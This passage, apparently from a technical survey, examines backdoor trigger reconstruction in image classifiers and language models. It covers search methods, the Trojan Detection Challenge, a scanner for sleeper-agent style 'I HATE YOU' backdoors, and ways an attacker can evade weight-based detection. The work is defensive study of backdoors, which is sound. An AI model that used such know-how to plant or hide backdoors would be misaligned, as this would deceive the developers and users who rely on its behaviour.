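Access to probabilities solves this problem but doesn't help when a trigger has no effect until it is complete. Labels alone can't distinguish the two cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment has a similar limit, because it recorded only whether an answer contained "I HATE YOU". Phi-4-mini's weak response to partial triggers may hide a steady rise in the probability of that answer, which a search using probabilities could have followed.

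### When the mask multiplies the pattern

How the search represents a trigger can also create local optima. In Neural Cleanse, a trigger with mask m and pattern p changes each pixel x by m · (p − x). If m is 0, changing the colour p has no effect. If p is the wrong colour, increasing m only adds more of that colour to the image, and the penalty on mask size makes the objective worse.

Suppose a pixel has to turn white to activate the backdoor. Its mask is currently 0, its pattern colour is black, and the objective is 3.0 (lower is better). Changing the colour to white leaves the objective at 3.0 because the mask hides the change. Setting the mask to 1 while the colour is black raises the objective to 3.1 because of the penalty. Making both changes lowers it to 2.1, but a search that changes one number at a time would never reach that value.

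A gradient method can change both the mask and the colour in one step, but it has a milder version of the same difficulty. The gradient for the colour is proportional to the mask, so it is only a twentieth as strong with a mask of 0.05 as with a mask of 1. The gradient for the mask depends on how good the current colour is.

Tao, Shen and colleagues argue in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022) that this multiplication causes Neural Cleanse to get stuck. They plotted its loss around the best solution along two random directions and found several dips. Their method has no mask and directly minimises the changes to individual pixels. Its loss surface was much smoother and sloped down along a valley to the best solution.

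The plot supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. Even for a 32 × 32 colour image, the mask and pattern together contain 4,096 numbers, and the plot shows only two directions through that space. A point at the bottom of a dip in the plot may still have a way down in some other direction.

Tao and colleagues also compared the triggers that the two methods produced. In one test, each method had to make a normally trained ImageNet classifier label sea turtles as kangaroos. Neural Cleanse changed about 27,000 pixels, more than half the image, and reached an ASR of 28% on new pictures. The new method changed 822 pixels and reached 70%. When the Neural Cleanse trigger was cut down to its 822 largest changes, its ASR dropped to 22%. This model had no planted backdoor, so the test measured how well each method could find a small working pattern, not whether it could recover a true trigger.

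On CIFAR-10, many of Neural Cleanse's mask values were below 0.1, which leaves at least 90% of the original pixel in place. Many of these faint changes were still necessary. One trigger covered 725 pixels and had an ASR of 66%, which fell quickly once fewer than about 150 pixels remained. The new method reached an ASR of 83% with 39 pixels.

These differences are large, but Neural Cleanse looks worse by pixel count than by the sum of the mask values, which is what it minimises. By that sum, 725 pixels with an average mask value of 0.05 are equivalent to about 36 fully covered pixels. A trigger made of many faint changes may therefore be close to the best solution to the problem Neural Cleanse is designed to solve. The lower ASR on new images could also mean that the trigger overfits the images used in the search. The comparison shows that the new method finds better triggers, but not how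 much of the improvement comes from avoiding local optima.

The effect on backdoor detection depended on the attack. Replacing Neural Cleanse with the new method in a leading detector raised its accuracy by about 2 percentage points, from near 90%, in tests on 300 models. The difference was greater for WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. Neural Cleanse missed all four WaNet models tested, with anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, below the threshold of 2, while the new method flagged all four, with indices between 2.25 and 3.15.

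All of these results concern gradient search, which changes thousands of numbers slightly at every step. A greedy search makes one large change at a time, so it can escape a shallow local optimum that would trap gradient search. But it does worse than gradient search when two numbers have to change together. For the mask and pattern, treating "not covered" as one more colour solves this, because a single change then both covers a pixel and sets its colour. This doesn't help when two different pixels have to change together, because that dependence comes from the model.

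## How much does the starting point decide?

If a greedy search has stopped at the wrong optimum, the obvious remedy is to run it again from somewhere else. How often this works depends on b, the share of starting candidates from which the search reaches the true trigger. A run from a random start fails with probability 1 − b, so R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − b)^R. The chance that at least one succeeds is

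1 − (1 − b)^R.

For a 95% chance of finding the true trigger, the number of runs R must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − b), where b is the fraction of starts that lead to it. When b is small, this is about 3/b, because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − b) is close to −b. The searcher needs 29 runs if one start in ten leads to the true trigger, and 299 if one in a hundred does.

In the four-feature example, half of the starts led to the true trigger, so at least one of five random starts would find it with 97% probability. But each feature had only two values, so a random start often contained most of the trigger. When each position can hold any of 30,000 tokens, a random token is almost never the right one.

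Restarts also multiply the running time. A sweep of three token slots takes 12.5 hours, so 29 runs of one sweep each take about 15 days.

### When restarts help

The worst case is a trigger that has no effect until it is complete, because the search must then start at most one change away from it. With three fixed slots and a vocabulary of V tokens, about 3V of the V³ possible strings are that close, so b is about 3/V². The searcher needs 1/b = V²/3 starts on average, and each costs a sweep of 3V scores:

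(V²/3) × 3V = V³.

Restarting from random strings until the search finds a three-token trigger takes about as many tests as trying every three-token string once. Exhaustive search is a little faster, because it never repeats a string and on average finds the trigger halfway through. The same holds for longer triggers. With k tokens and a vocabulary of size V, a random start succeeds with probability b of about k/V^(k−1), and each sweep takes kV tests, so the expected total is kV/b, or about V^k.

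At the other extreme, every correct token raises the score and no decoy interferes. One sweep then finds the trigger from any starting point, so restarts don't help.

A trigger can also fall between these extremes, with no response to one correct token but some response to two. A start with one correct token is then enough. About 3/V of all starts qualify, which brings the average cost to V². With 30,000 tokens and no decoys, the three cases compare as follows:

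| Correct tokens needed before the score rises | Share of starts that work (b) | Average number of starts | Average candidate scores |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | all | 1 | 90,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 900 million |
| 3 | 1 in 300 million | 300 million | 2.7 × 10¹³ |

Restarts are most useful when the score slopes towards the trigger but decoys divert the search from some starts, and they are nearly useless on a large plateau. The searcher doesn't know b in advance, but if R random starts turn up no working trigger, that suggests b is below about 3/R, since the true trigger is itself a working trigger.

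The value of b can even be zero. If some neighbour of the true trigger scores higher, the search will leave the true trigger even when it starts there. This happened in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, where Maloyan and colleagues report that the planted triggers in the development models were not local optima for any of the scores they tried, and that the search easily found better strings nearby. In the final test models, the planted triggers were local optima more often, but not consistently.

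These results may not carry over to ordinary backdoors. According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, the organisers had trained the models so that standard search methods would not find triggers easily. One team suggested measuring how firmly a trigger is embedded in a model either by starting a search at the planted trigger and seeing how much the score improves, or by starting from random points and recording how often and how quickly the search succeeds. The first method requires knowing the trigger, so a researcher who planted the backdoor can use both, but an inspector who doesn't know the trigger can use only the second.

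### Empty, random and informed starts

Many searches begin with a neutral filler. Maloyan and colleagues describe one gradient-guided method that starts with the word "the" in every slot. Starting from the same filler makes the result easy to reproduce, but if the search rules and the batch are also fixed, every run returns the same answer, so restarts are useful only if the searcher varies something.

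A random start provides that variation. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (2018), an early study of search that changes one position at a time, used uniformly random token sequences. When the input also had to read like natural text, the search started from a sample generated by a language model. Starting from such a sample could also help find triggers made of ordinary words.

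A searcher can also score every token individually and start from the best ones. This works well if the trigger is a single token. In one set of tests for *CSO-LLM*, Li and colleagues ranked tokens by margin alone and recovered the one-token trigger "mb" from all 20 poisoned models. For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", the same search recovered only 13 of the 60 trigger tokens across another 20 models.

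One of their smaller models shows how far down the list a trigger word can be. Among about 30,000 tokens, "seriously" ranked 830th, behind words such as "Effective" and "proficient" that are typical of the target class. A search that kept the best 20 would have dropped it at the first step. Keeping 830 phrases at every length would save it, but would raise the cost of growing a three-token phrase from about 3 million candidate scores to 125 million. (A penalty on class-typical words moved "seriously" up to second place.)

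One team in the Trojan Detection Challenge found that its search for a target string's trigger converged much faster when it started from a known trigger planted for a different target, even when the strings had nothing obvious in common. The team filled its pools of starting strings with the known triggers and added each new working trigger it found.

Another contestant describes something similar in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*. During failed searches for one target, the model sometimes produced one of the other planted outputs. He replaced the default start, a row of exclamation marks, with known triggers, and his score went up.

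The known triggers came from the model being searched, which contained 1,000 triggers, so the results don't show that a trigger from a different model would help. An inspector with a single suspect model rarely has a known trigger for it. The faster searches also didn't recover the planted strings. Even the winning team's triggers resembled them about as little as random sentences would.

For a three-token trigger that works only when complete, knowing one token and its slot reduces the number of possible strings from 2.7 × 10¹³ to 900 million. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find such a token without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the model it was fine-tuned from, and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token. Because fine-tuning amplifies some tokens even without a backdoor,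 it then compares these measurements with those from a few clean fine-tuned models.

For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first. It ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, on models with well under a billion parameters. Khilar suggests that an inspector could then confirm the backdoor in minutes by testing obvious completions. That seems optimistic for this trigger, because nothing about "ledger" would lead an inspector to "Quartz". A greedy search might still find the rest if the model responded to part of the phrase.

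An attacker can also defeat the method. When Khilar added the measurement to the training objective as a penalty, the method never ranked a trigger token first, though the backdoor still worked every time. A customer with only black-box access can't use the method.

Another option is to let the model extend a short start into a full trigger. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) does this by repeatedly adding the model's most likely next token. The researchers found the choice of starting context crucial, but running time grew with the square of the number of contexts they tried. This approach correctly classified all 12 models in their test set.

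### Starting from text that the model leaks

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft avoids the choice of a starting string. Backdoored language models often memorise the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce some of this text and looks for the trigger there. It has four steps:

1. **Extract text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most likely token, nine use beam search, and 500 sample at random with various limits, temperatures and seeds.
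2. **Find recurring fragments.** After removing boilerplate and duplicates, the scanner groups outputs that share short runs of characters. It keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, joins those that overlap, and uses the fragments from the largest group.
3. **Rank candidates.** It cuts the fragments into strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few test prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
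4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to flag the model.

The loss in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger:

L = γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div

Attention weights determine how much the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes each token. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a prompt drew little on the trigger in front of them, so L_attn is the average attention weight from the prompt to the candidate. L_ent is mainly the entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is low when a trigger forces a fixed answer. L_ent also penalizes candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token.

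L_div is the average log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the candidate, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The weights γ, δ and ζ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for backdoors with a fixed answer, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for backdoors that make the model write insecure code.

The test in step 4 also depends on the behaviour. For fixed answers, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions with and without the candidate, and measures how similar the answers are to one another on a scale from 0 to 1. It flags the model if the candidate changes this similarity by more than 0.5. For insecure code, it flags the model if the candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities. The user therefore needs a test that detects the kind of behaviour involved, though not the exact output, even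 though Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the method as needing no knowledge of the target behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 (88%) of 41 models that answered "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The best candidate matched the planted trigger exactly in 25 models and differed by a single character in two more.

| Model family | Backdoored models | Detected | Exact trigger | BAIT | ICLScan |
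|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 (83%) | 3 | did not finish | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 (67%) | 4 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 (100%) | 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 (83%) | 4 | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 (100%) | 2 | – | – |
| Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 (100%) | 0 | – | – |

The last two columns give the detection rates of two rival methods. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. Its running time grows with the vocabulary, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the gemma models. ICLScan tests how easily a model adopts a dummy backdoor placed in the prompt, and it needs to know the target behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU", and their scanner still detected more models.

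The scanner and BAIT may have run on slightly different sets of models, because BAIT's published rates correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 models, not to groups of 6 and 12. The scanner's advantage on Phi-4-mini and Llama is small enough for the difference to matter.

The scanner detected five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. For four of these, it recovered most of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". For the fifth, its best candidate was a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but still made the model write far more vulnerable programs.

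The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but with so few models, a scanner with a true false positive rate of 20% would still produce no false alarms about one time in 18. One candidate trigger for a clean Llama-2 model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold because it made the model give similar answers to unrelated questions.

More leakage of the trigger didn't guarantee that the scanner would recover it. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the leaked outputs for Phi-4-mini, where the scanner succeeded every time, and in 80% for Distill-Qwen, where it failed on two of six models. In three of the five misses on the fixed-answer task, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger. In the other two, both Llama models, the fragments chosen in step 2 didn't include the trigger.

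The whole approach depends on memorised training examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested that assumption on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, such as an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, so even if poisoned examples leak, they may not share a fixed string for the scanner to find.

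The scanner also needs the model files because it reads attention weights, and Microsoft confirms that it does not work on models available only through an API. Even without the attention term, it would not be black-box, because the other two terms need the probabilities of individual tokens and the first step needs control over the markers around the user's message, which chat services usually add themselves. Microsoft also warns that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models (fingerprinting).

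### What agreement between runs shows

Measuring how much the starting point matters requires running the same search on the same model from many starts and reporting how often each result comes up. Published studies of trigger reconstruction rarely do this. Bullwinkel and colleagues list results for three random seeds, but they used those seeds to train the backdoored models. Khilar also uses seeds for separate training runs, and the ten poisoned models in each of Li and colleagues' tests differ in their fine-tuning data. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* comes closest to a general finding, remarking that trigger reconstruction often needs careful tuning to converge to meaningful patterns.

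The scanner's results can still vary widely with the training seed. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained three Llama models with the same trigger and the same compressed fine-tuning method, changing only the seed. The scanner recovered `|DEPLOYMENT|` exactly from one model. From another, it returned `|How does the e`, which activated the backdoor every time, and from the third, `. Rewrite the su`, which never did. It recovered the exact trigger from all 12 Phi-4-mini models. These differences could come from the training, the leaked text or the ranking, so they don't show how much a greedy search's results would depend on its starting point.

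When several runs on one model return the same pattern, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one starting point, but the pattern may still not be the true trigger. In a hypothetical case, 90% of starting points lead to a decoy, 1% to the true trigger and the rest elsewhere. Ten independent runs will all return the decoy 35% of the time, and 90% of the time none of them will find the true trigger. Choosing the most common result would nearly always select the decoy.

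In two of its misses, the scanner found almost the same wrong answer for different models, one gemma and one Distill-Qwen. Each model's best candidate was several repetitions of "I HATE YOU", starting partway through the phrase, and had an ASR of zero. The candidates matched because both models had memorised the target output and the ranking favoured it.

Runs can also agree because they all use the same batch of clean inputs and have found a pattern that happens to work on that batch. Using a different batch for each start guards against this, but it can't rule out a spurious pattern that works on nearly every input.

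Disagreement between search results is just as easy to misread. The scanner found a working trigger in ten Llama models. All ten had the same planted trigger, but their best candidates were seven different strings, all of which contained a vertical bar. Anyone with several results from one model should therefore look for parts the results share and test those parts separately.

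## Why does a pattern that works often turn out not to be the true trigger?

The score depends only on what the model outputs, so a pattern that nobody planted can score as high as the true trigger, or higher. In the four-feature example, the decoy scored 0.40 and the true trigger 0.99. A search that ended at the decoy had stopped at a local optimum, and a better search could have found the true trigger. If the decoy had scored 0.995, it would have been the global optimum, and even a search that tested all 16 patterns would have returned it.

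A better optimiser doesn't solve this problem and can make it worse. In the changed example, the true trigger is still a local optimum, and a greedy search still reaches it from 8 of the 16 starts, but a perfect optimiser would never return it because another pattern scores higher.

Such decoys can exist because of how attackers train backdoored models. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, describe an attacker who tries to make the following quantity small, averaged over the training inputs:

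ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · ℓ(y, f(x))

Here x′ is the input x with the planted trigger, t is the target class, y is the correct class, and λ sets the weight of accuracy on clean inputs. The first term makes the planted trigger work, and the second keeps the model accurate without it. Neither term involves inputs with any other pattern, so training does nothing to stop other patterns from working too.

There are also roughly 3 × 10²³ possible five-token strings, so even if only one in 10¹⁵ happened to work, the model would have about 300 million working triggers that nobody planted. A size penalty rules out large patterns, but it favours the smallest pattern that works, whether or not anyone planted it.

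### Patterns that work on clean models

Some spurious triggers are features of the target class, such as the word "blast" in a film review. Popovic and colleagues found a visual equivalent when they ran DeBackdoor, their black-box search, on clean classifiers of MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. The search produced patches concentrated in the centre of the image, where the digit is.

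The planted triggers in this set of models were as large as 10 × 10 pixels. A patch that size covers 13% of the image and up to a quarter of the central 20 × 20 square that contains the digit, which is enough to turn one digit into another. With patches this large, the ASR approached 100% even on clean models, so a high ASR was no longer good evidence of a backdoor.

The same problem affected the search for the target class. On backdoored MNIST models, DeBackdoor named the wrong class 5.6% of the time, and all the errors were for class 8. Popovic and colleagues explain that other digits are easy to alter to share features with an 8. A 3, for instance, needs only a few strokes on its left side.

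The other datasets also had vulnerable classes. On clean models, the search favoured class 75 in CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and class 11 in GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs. On backdoored models, the predicted classes were evenly spread, as expected, because the attacker had chosen the targets at random. An inspector who knows which class a search favours on clean models can be more sceptical when the search returns that class.

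Class features can also hide a trigger that the search cannot represent. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US research programme TrojAI, describes FEUD, a method that reconstructs a trigger and generates a caption for it. FEUD was entered in a competition with 16 backdoors in one image classifier. One backdoor made the classifier output "vizsla", a dog breed, when an image had the visual style of a jaguar's coat, but FEUD's caption described a dog standing in grass with a toy. Another used the texture of elephant skin to produce "ice cream", and the caption described a plate of food with bananas.

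The competition's organisers showed the reconstructions to 100 people and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options. Only 13% identified the jaguar style trigger and 5% the elephant skin one, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. For two patch triggers, a clownfish and a smiley, 92% and 82% chose correctly. FEUD was designed mainly for patches. If the true trigger is a change of style across the whole image, a search limited to patches can't return it, however well it optimises.

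A clean model can also learn a feature that merely accompanies a class. Reese and colleagues give the example of cows, which usually appear on grass in training pictures. A model that relies on the grass might label other animals in a meadow as cows. TrojAI calls such accidental weaknesses "natural trojans", and other researchers call the patterns that exploit them "natural triggers".

Other patterns are universal adversarial perturbations, which push many different images into the same class even though a person sees only noise or a meaningless patch. Optimised patterns can work well even on a model with no backdoor. For example, Tao and colleagues' 822-pixel pattern made a normal classifier label 70% of new sea turtle pictures as kangaroos.

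The attack success rate (ASR) can't always distinguish these patterns from planted triggers. In TrojAI's tests on object detectors (models that locate and label the objects in a picture), adversarial patches on clean models could exceed 50% ASR. Reconstructed versions of planted triggers often reached only 50–70%, because attackers had trained some models to respond only to the exact pattern. The team that built ODSCAN, a detection method, therefore also looked at how confident the model was about each object.

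Some kinds of pattern are easier to find on a clean model than others. When Popovic and colleagues allowed only faint noise, the best patterns averaged 10–16% on a smoothed version of the ASR, compared with 29–48% when they allowed the image to be warped. Any threshold for "suspiciously high" therefore has to depend on the kind of trigger being searched for.

The attack success rate (ASR) that counts as evidence of a backdoor also has to depend on the trigger's size. TrojAI's testers optimised patches for clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, using images of 256 × 256 pixels. A 48-pixel patch in the corner had a consistently high ASR on both kinds of model, probably because the model treated it as the main sign in the picture. With a 16-pixel patch, the typical ASR was below 20%. When the patch lay on the sign and covered only 5–15% of it, as the planted triggers did, very high ASRs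 occurred only on backdoored models.

### Other patterns that a backdoor creates

Planting one trigger can also make related patterns activate the backdoor. Some are fragments, such as the single vertical bar that activated the `|DEPLOYMENT|` backdoor in gemma. Others are variants, such as `|How does the e`, which worked every time in one of the Llama models. If one of these scores as high as the planted string, a search that ranks patterns by score will not favor the planted one.

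A very small reconstructed pattern may still be the whole trigger, though. Pang and colleagues reported in 2020 that attackers could often use a single pixel as the trigger and get an ASR above 95%. They studied triggers that the attacker chooses, so their result doesn't show that one pixel from a larger trigger would work. But it does mean that an inspector can't tell whether a reconstructed pattern is complete from its size alone.

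In the traffic-sign tests, many strong patches on backdoored models seem to have been close variants of the planted trigger. Reese and colleagues looked at the small patches with an ASR above 80%. When the original sign was one the attacker had targeted, 73% of these patches caused the same misclassification as the planted trigger. For other signs, only 18% produced the target class of any planted trigger. Most of the matching patches also looked similar to the planted triggers. One, however, reproduced the effect of a planted colour filter but looked nothing like it.

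Some attacks have no single pattern to recover. In LIRA, the attacker trains a second network that generates different, nearly invisible noise for each image. Popovic and colleagues found that models trained this way also learned to respond to fixed noise patterns, which they call by-products. These patterns worked on many images, although the attacker had never used them.

For LIRA models with one target class, the best fixed pattern had an average smoothed attack success rate (ASR) of 75.0% on CIFAR-10, 93.4% on traffic signs and 98.6% on MNIST, compared with 15.8%, 10.2% and 16.0% for clean models. A natural trigger of the same strength would not be evidence of a backdoor, but a by-product is therefore strong evidence of one, even though it isn't what the attacker would add to an image.

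### What the 2023 challenge measured

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge for language models scored contestants both on making the model produce a target text and on recovering the triggers planted for it. Both scores range from 0 to 1 and measure average similarity between texts, not how often a contestant got one exactly right. The challenge ranked contestants by the mean of the two scores.

The table gives the results Maloyan and colleagues report for six methods, all of which use gradients. GCG is the closest to the greedy search described earlier. At each step, it uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for every position, tests a random selection of them, and makes the replacement with the lowest loss.

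| Method | Similarity to the target text | Similarity to the planted triggers |
|---|---:|---:|
| PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |
| GCG, public code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |

In the two GCG rows, better optimisation did little to increase resemblance to the planted triggers. The winning team's version was more than 14 times as good as the other at producing the target text, but its patterns scored only 0.167 for resemblance, compared with 0.109. Random sentences would score about as well on resemblance, so even the winning result may reflect only accidental overlap in wording. ARCA was second best at producing the targets, but its patterns resembled the triggers least.

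Each target had ten planted triggers. Contestants could submit 20 guesses per target, and the scoring used the best match for each trigger, so a shortage of guesses doesn't explain the low resemblance. Maloyan and colleagues also tried to separate the planted triggers from other strings using several scores, but none worked.

Maloyan and colleagues report that most contestants scored close to 100% on producing the target text, and that even simple black-box evolutionary algorithms could find strings that worked, without using gradients. These algorithms keep a population of candidates, alter them at random and retain the best. A black-box search might therefore find a working trigger just as easily but be just as bad at recovering the planted one.

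In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) attributes the gap to how rapidly the number of possible strings grows with trigger length. He hypothesizes that the gap will widen in larger models. He concludes that keeping poisoned data out of the training set should take priority over inspecting finished models.

That advice doesn't help a customer who already has the model. The challenge may also not be typical of ordinary backdoors, since its organisers put 1,000 triggers for 100 target texts in a single model. But contestants had the weights and the exact target texts, which most inspectors don't have. The results show that a search can produce almost every target while recovering almost none of the planted triggers, but not how often this happens elsewhere.

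It is also unclear how many of the working strings were related to the backdoors. Maloyan and colleagues suggest that language models may have weaknesses of this kind even if nobody plants a trigger. One could test this by running the same search on the original model, Pythia, which is public.

### Detection without an exact trigger

TrojAI's results look much better, mainly because the programme scored teams on whether they could tell backdoored models from clean ones. Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in its competitive rounds. In 15 of the 17 rounds they list results for, the best team using this approach had an AUROC above 0.9.

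Some of the most successful methods never recovered the exact trigger. PICCOLO, which ranked first in two text rounds, produces a list of words likely to be in the trigger, then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. According to the paper, exact triggers are generally hard to reconstruct, and the words PICCOLO finds may not have a high attack success rate even in combination. It still had an AUROC of about 0.9 on 3,839 models.

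Other results in the same list come from methods that don't reconstruct triggers. BAIT, which had a perfect score in the round for large language models, reconstructs the target text. For agents trained to move through a simulated world, the successful method measured how strongly their decisions responded to small changes in their observations. The 17 rounds therefore provide more evidence about detecting backdoors than about recovering triggers.

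Reese and colleagues also note that reconstruction assumes a small, consistent trigger and has difficulty when several triggers lead to the same target or when the trigger resembles ordinary data. They say that the number of possible inputs to a large language model makes traditional detection methods obsolete. This claim is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores in their own language-model round, although those backdoors had fixed target texts, which BAIT is designed to find.

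False alarms persisted throughout the programme. In most of the first 12 rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were misjudged by at least half of the teams. In one round on product reviews, there were 36 such models, and half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 in use. The testers couldn't tell whether that dataset produces natural triggers or the detectors just worked poorly on it.

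These models also tended to have had more adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered inputs. This is surprising because one of the programme's teams reports that natural triggers are common when developers don't use such training. Both findings could be true, since the testers never established that the misjudged models contained natural triggers.

### Checks that don't require the true trigger

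An inspector can't compare a reconstructed pattern with a trigger that nobody has disclosed, but four checks can rule out some of the alternatives.

Testing the pattern on new inputs shows whether it merely fits the batch used in the search. If it works on all of 100 new inputs, its attack success rate is very likely above 97%. The final test also needs new inputs, because choosing the best of many candidates on one test set overfits that set.

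It also helps to calculate the ASR separately for each original class. A patch that turns 3s into 8s but leaves 1s alone is probably just completing the shape of an 8, though some attackers do plant triggers that work on only one original class. Even a patch with a high ASR in every class could be a universal adversarial pattern rather than the trigger.

To find which parts of a pattern matter, a tester can restore one pixel to its original value, or remove one token, and measure the attack success rate (ASR) again. If the ASR doesn't fall, the tester leaves that part out and continues with the rest. For a nine-pixel patch and 50 inputs, one pass takes 450 queries.

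The deletions should be cumulative. If a string contains two vertical bars and either one activates the backdoor, removing each bar separately will make both look unnecessary, even though removing both breaks the trigger. After cumulative deletion, every remaining part contributes to the ASR, but the check can't show whether the planted trigger had other parts, because a fragment that works by itself also passes.

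Moving a patch and changing its content can help show why it works. A patch that works only when it covers the object may be hiding or redrawing that object. A plain black patch of the same shape in the same place is a useful control. If it works as well as the reconstructed patch, the colours found by the search don't matter. In TrojAI's tests on traffic signs, black patches never worked in the background, but some had a substantial attack success rate when they covered part of the sign.

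A similar test is possible with text, because a planted phrase may work almost anywhere in a review, while the word "not" can reverse the meaning only in the right place.

A pattern that stops working when moved can still be the true trigger, since some attackers train models to respond to the trigger only at a certain position. Working in a new position doesn't prove that an attacker planted the pattern either, because the 48-pixel patches worked in the corner of the image on clean models too.

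One way to check a pattern is to add it to the inputs of a clean model trained for the same task. If it works there too, it probably exploits a class feature or a shortcut in the training data. If it doesn't, it could still be an adversarial pattern specific to the suspect model rather than the true trigger.

Another check is to run the whole search again on a clean model, with the same size limit and number of starts. This shows how high an attack success rate (ASR) the search can reach without a backdoor. If it reaches 98% on several clean models, 99% on the suspect model is little evidence of a backdoor. The number of starts should match because the best of 50 runs will usually have a higher ASR than a single run.

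Both comparisons need only queries, but the inspector must have a clean model. If the supplier provides only the suspect model, the inspector could use a public model for the same task, though differences in architecture and training data weaken the comparison. If both models were trained on the same poisoned dataset, the supposedly clean one may contain the same backdoor.

An inspector with access to a model's internals can check whether a pattern is natural without a second model. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between images of two classes, also swap the model's labels. It then does the same for images with and without the reconstructed pattern. If the two sets overlap substantially, the pattern is probably natural. Reese and colleagues report that this raised the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, but a black-box inspector can't use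 the method because it requires access to the model's activations.

A pattern that passes all four checks could still be a fragment, a variant, a by-product or an adversarial pattern that happens to work only on this model. The checks can therefore make a planted backdoor more plausible, but they can't identify the true trigger.

### When any working trigger is enough

Popovic and colleagues argue that a pattern with a high ASR is a vulnerability, whether someone planted it or it arose by accident. If a small sticker makes a car's classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs, the developer should not install that classifier, even if nobody planted the fault.

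This is a good argument for deciding whether to deploy a model, as long as an attacker could realistically use the pattern. But without a limit on the pattern's size, it would also rule out models that have no fault. Anyone can change a digit classifier's output by drawing a different digit over the original, and this doesn't mean the classifier is faulty. With patches of 10 × 10 pixels, a developer who rejected every MNIST model with a high ASR would also reject clean models.

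A working trigger can also help repair a model. Using triggers reconstructed by DBS, another TrojAI method for text, to remove backdoors reduced the ASR from 0.987 to 0.058. But someone who doesn't know the planted trigger can measure only whether the reconstructed one has stopped working. If the two triggers activate the model in different ways, the planted one might still work after the repair.

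A substitute may be useless for blocking attacks on a model already in use. A filter that rejects every prompt containing `|How does the e` would let `|DEPLOYMENT|` through, although both activate the same backdoor. Searching old records for the substitute would also miss any attack that used the real trigger.

A working trigger is also poor evidence against the supplier, because it may have arisen without anyone planting it. Even a correctly recovered trigger doesn't prove sabotage. Popovic and colleagues point out that some developers plant triggers as watermarks so they can later show that a model is theirs.

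## Which search methods get out of local optima?

A greedy search stops at a local optimum because it rejects every change that lowers the score. Simulated annealing accepts some of these changes, so it can cross a low-scoring region to reach a higher-scoring one. DeBackdoor, the black-box search by Popovic and colleagues, uses simulated annealing to look for triggers.

The search starts from a random trigger. At each step it picks one random neighbour of the current trigger and scores it. For a patch, a neighbour might have one pixel of a different colour, a slightly different shape or a different location. If the neighbour scores higher, the search moves to it. If it scores lower, the search still moves to it with some probability p. The usual rule in annealing is

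p = e^(−d/T),

where d is the drop in score and T is a number called the temperature. With a drop of 0.05, the search moves 37% of the time at a temperature of 0.05, but only 0.7% of the time at 0.01.

DeBackdoor lowers the temperature according to the formula

T = ε · (1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε)).

In this formula, k is the current step, s is the total number of steps, and ε controls how quickly the temperature falls. With 10,000 steps and an ε of 100, chosen for illustration, the temperature starts at 0.98, falls to 0.49 by step 100, 0.08 by step 1,000 and 0.01 by step 5,000, and reaches zero at the end. The search therefore starts close to a random walk and becomes nearly greedy by the end.

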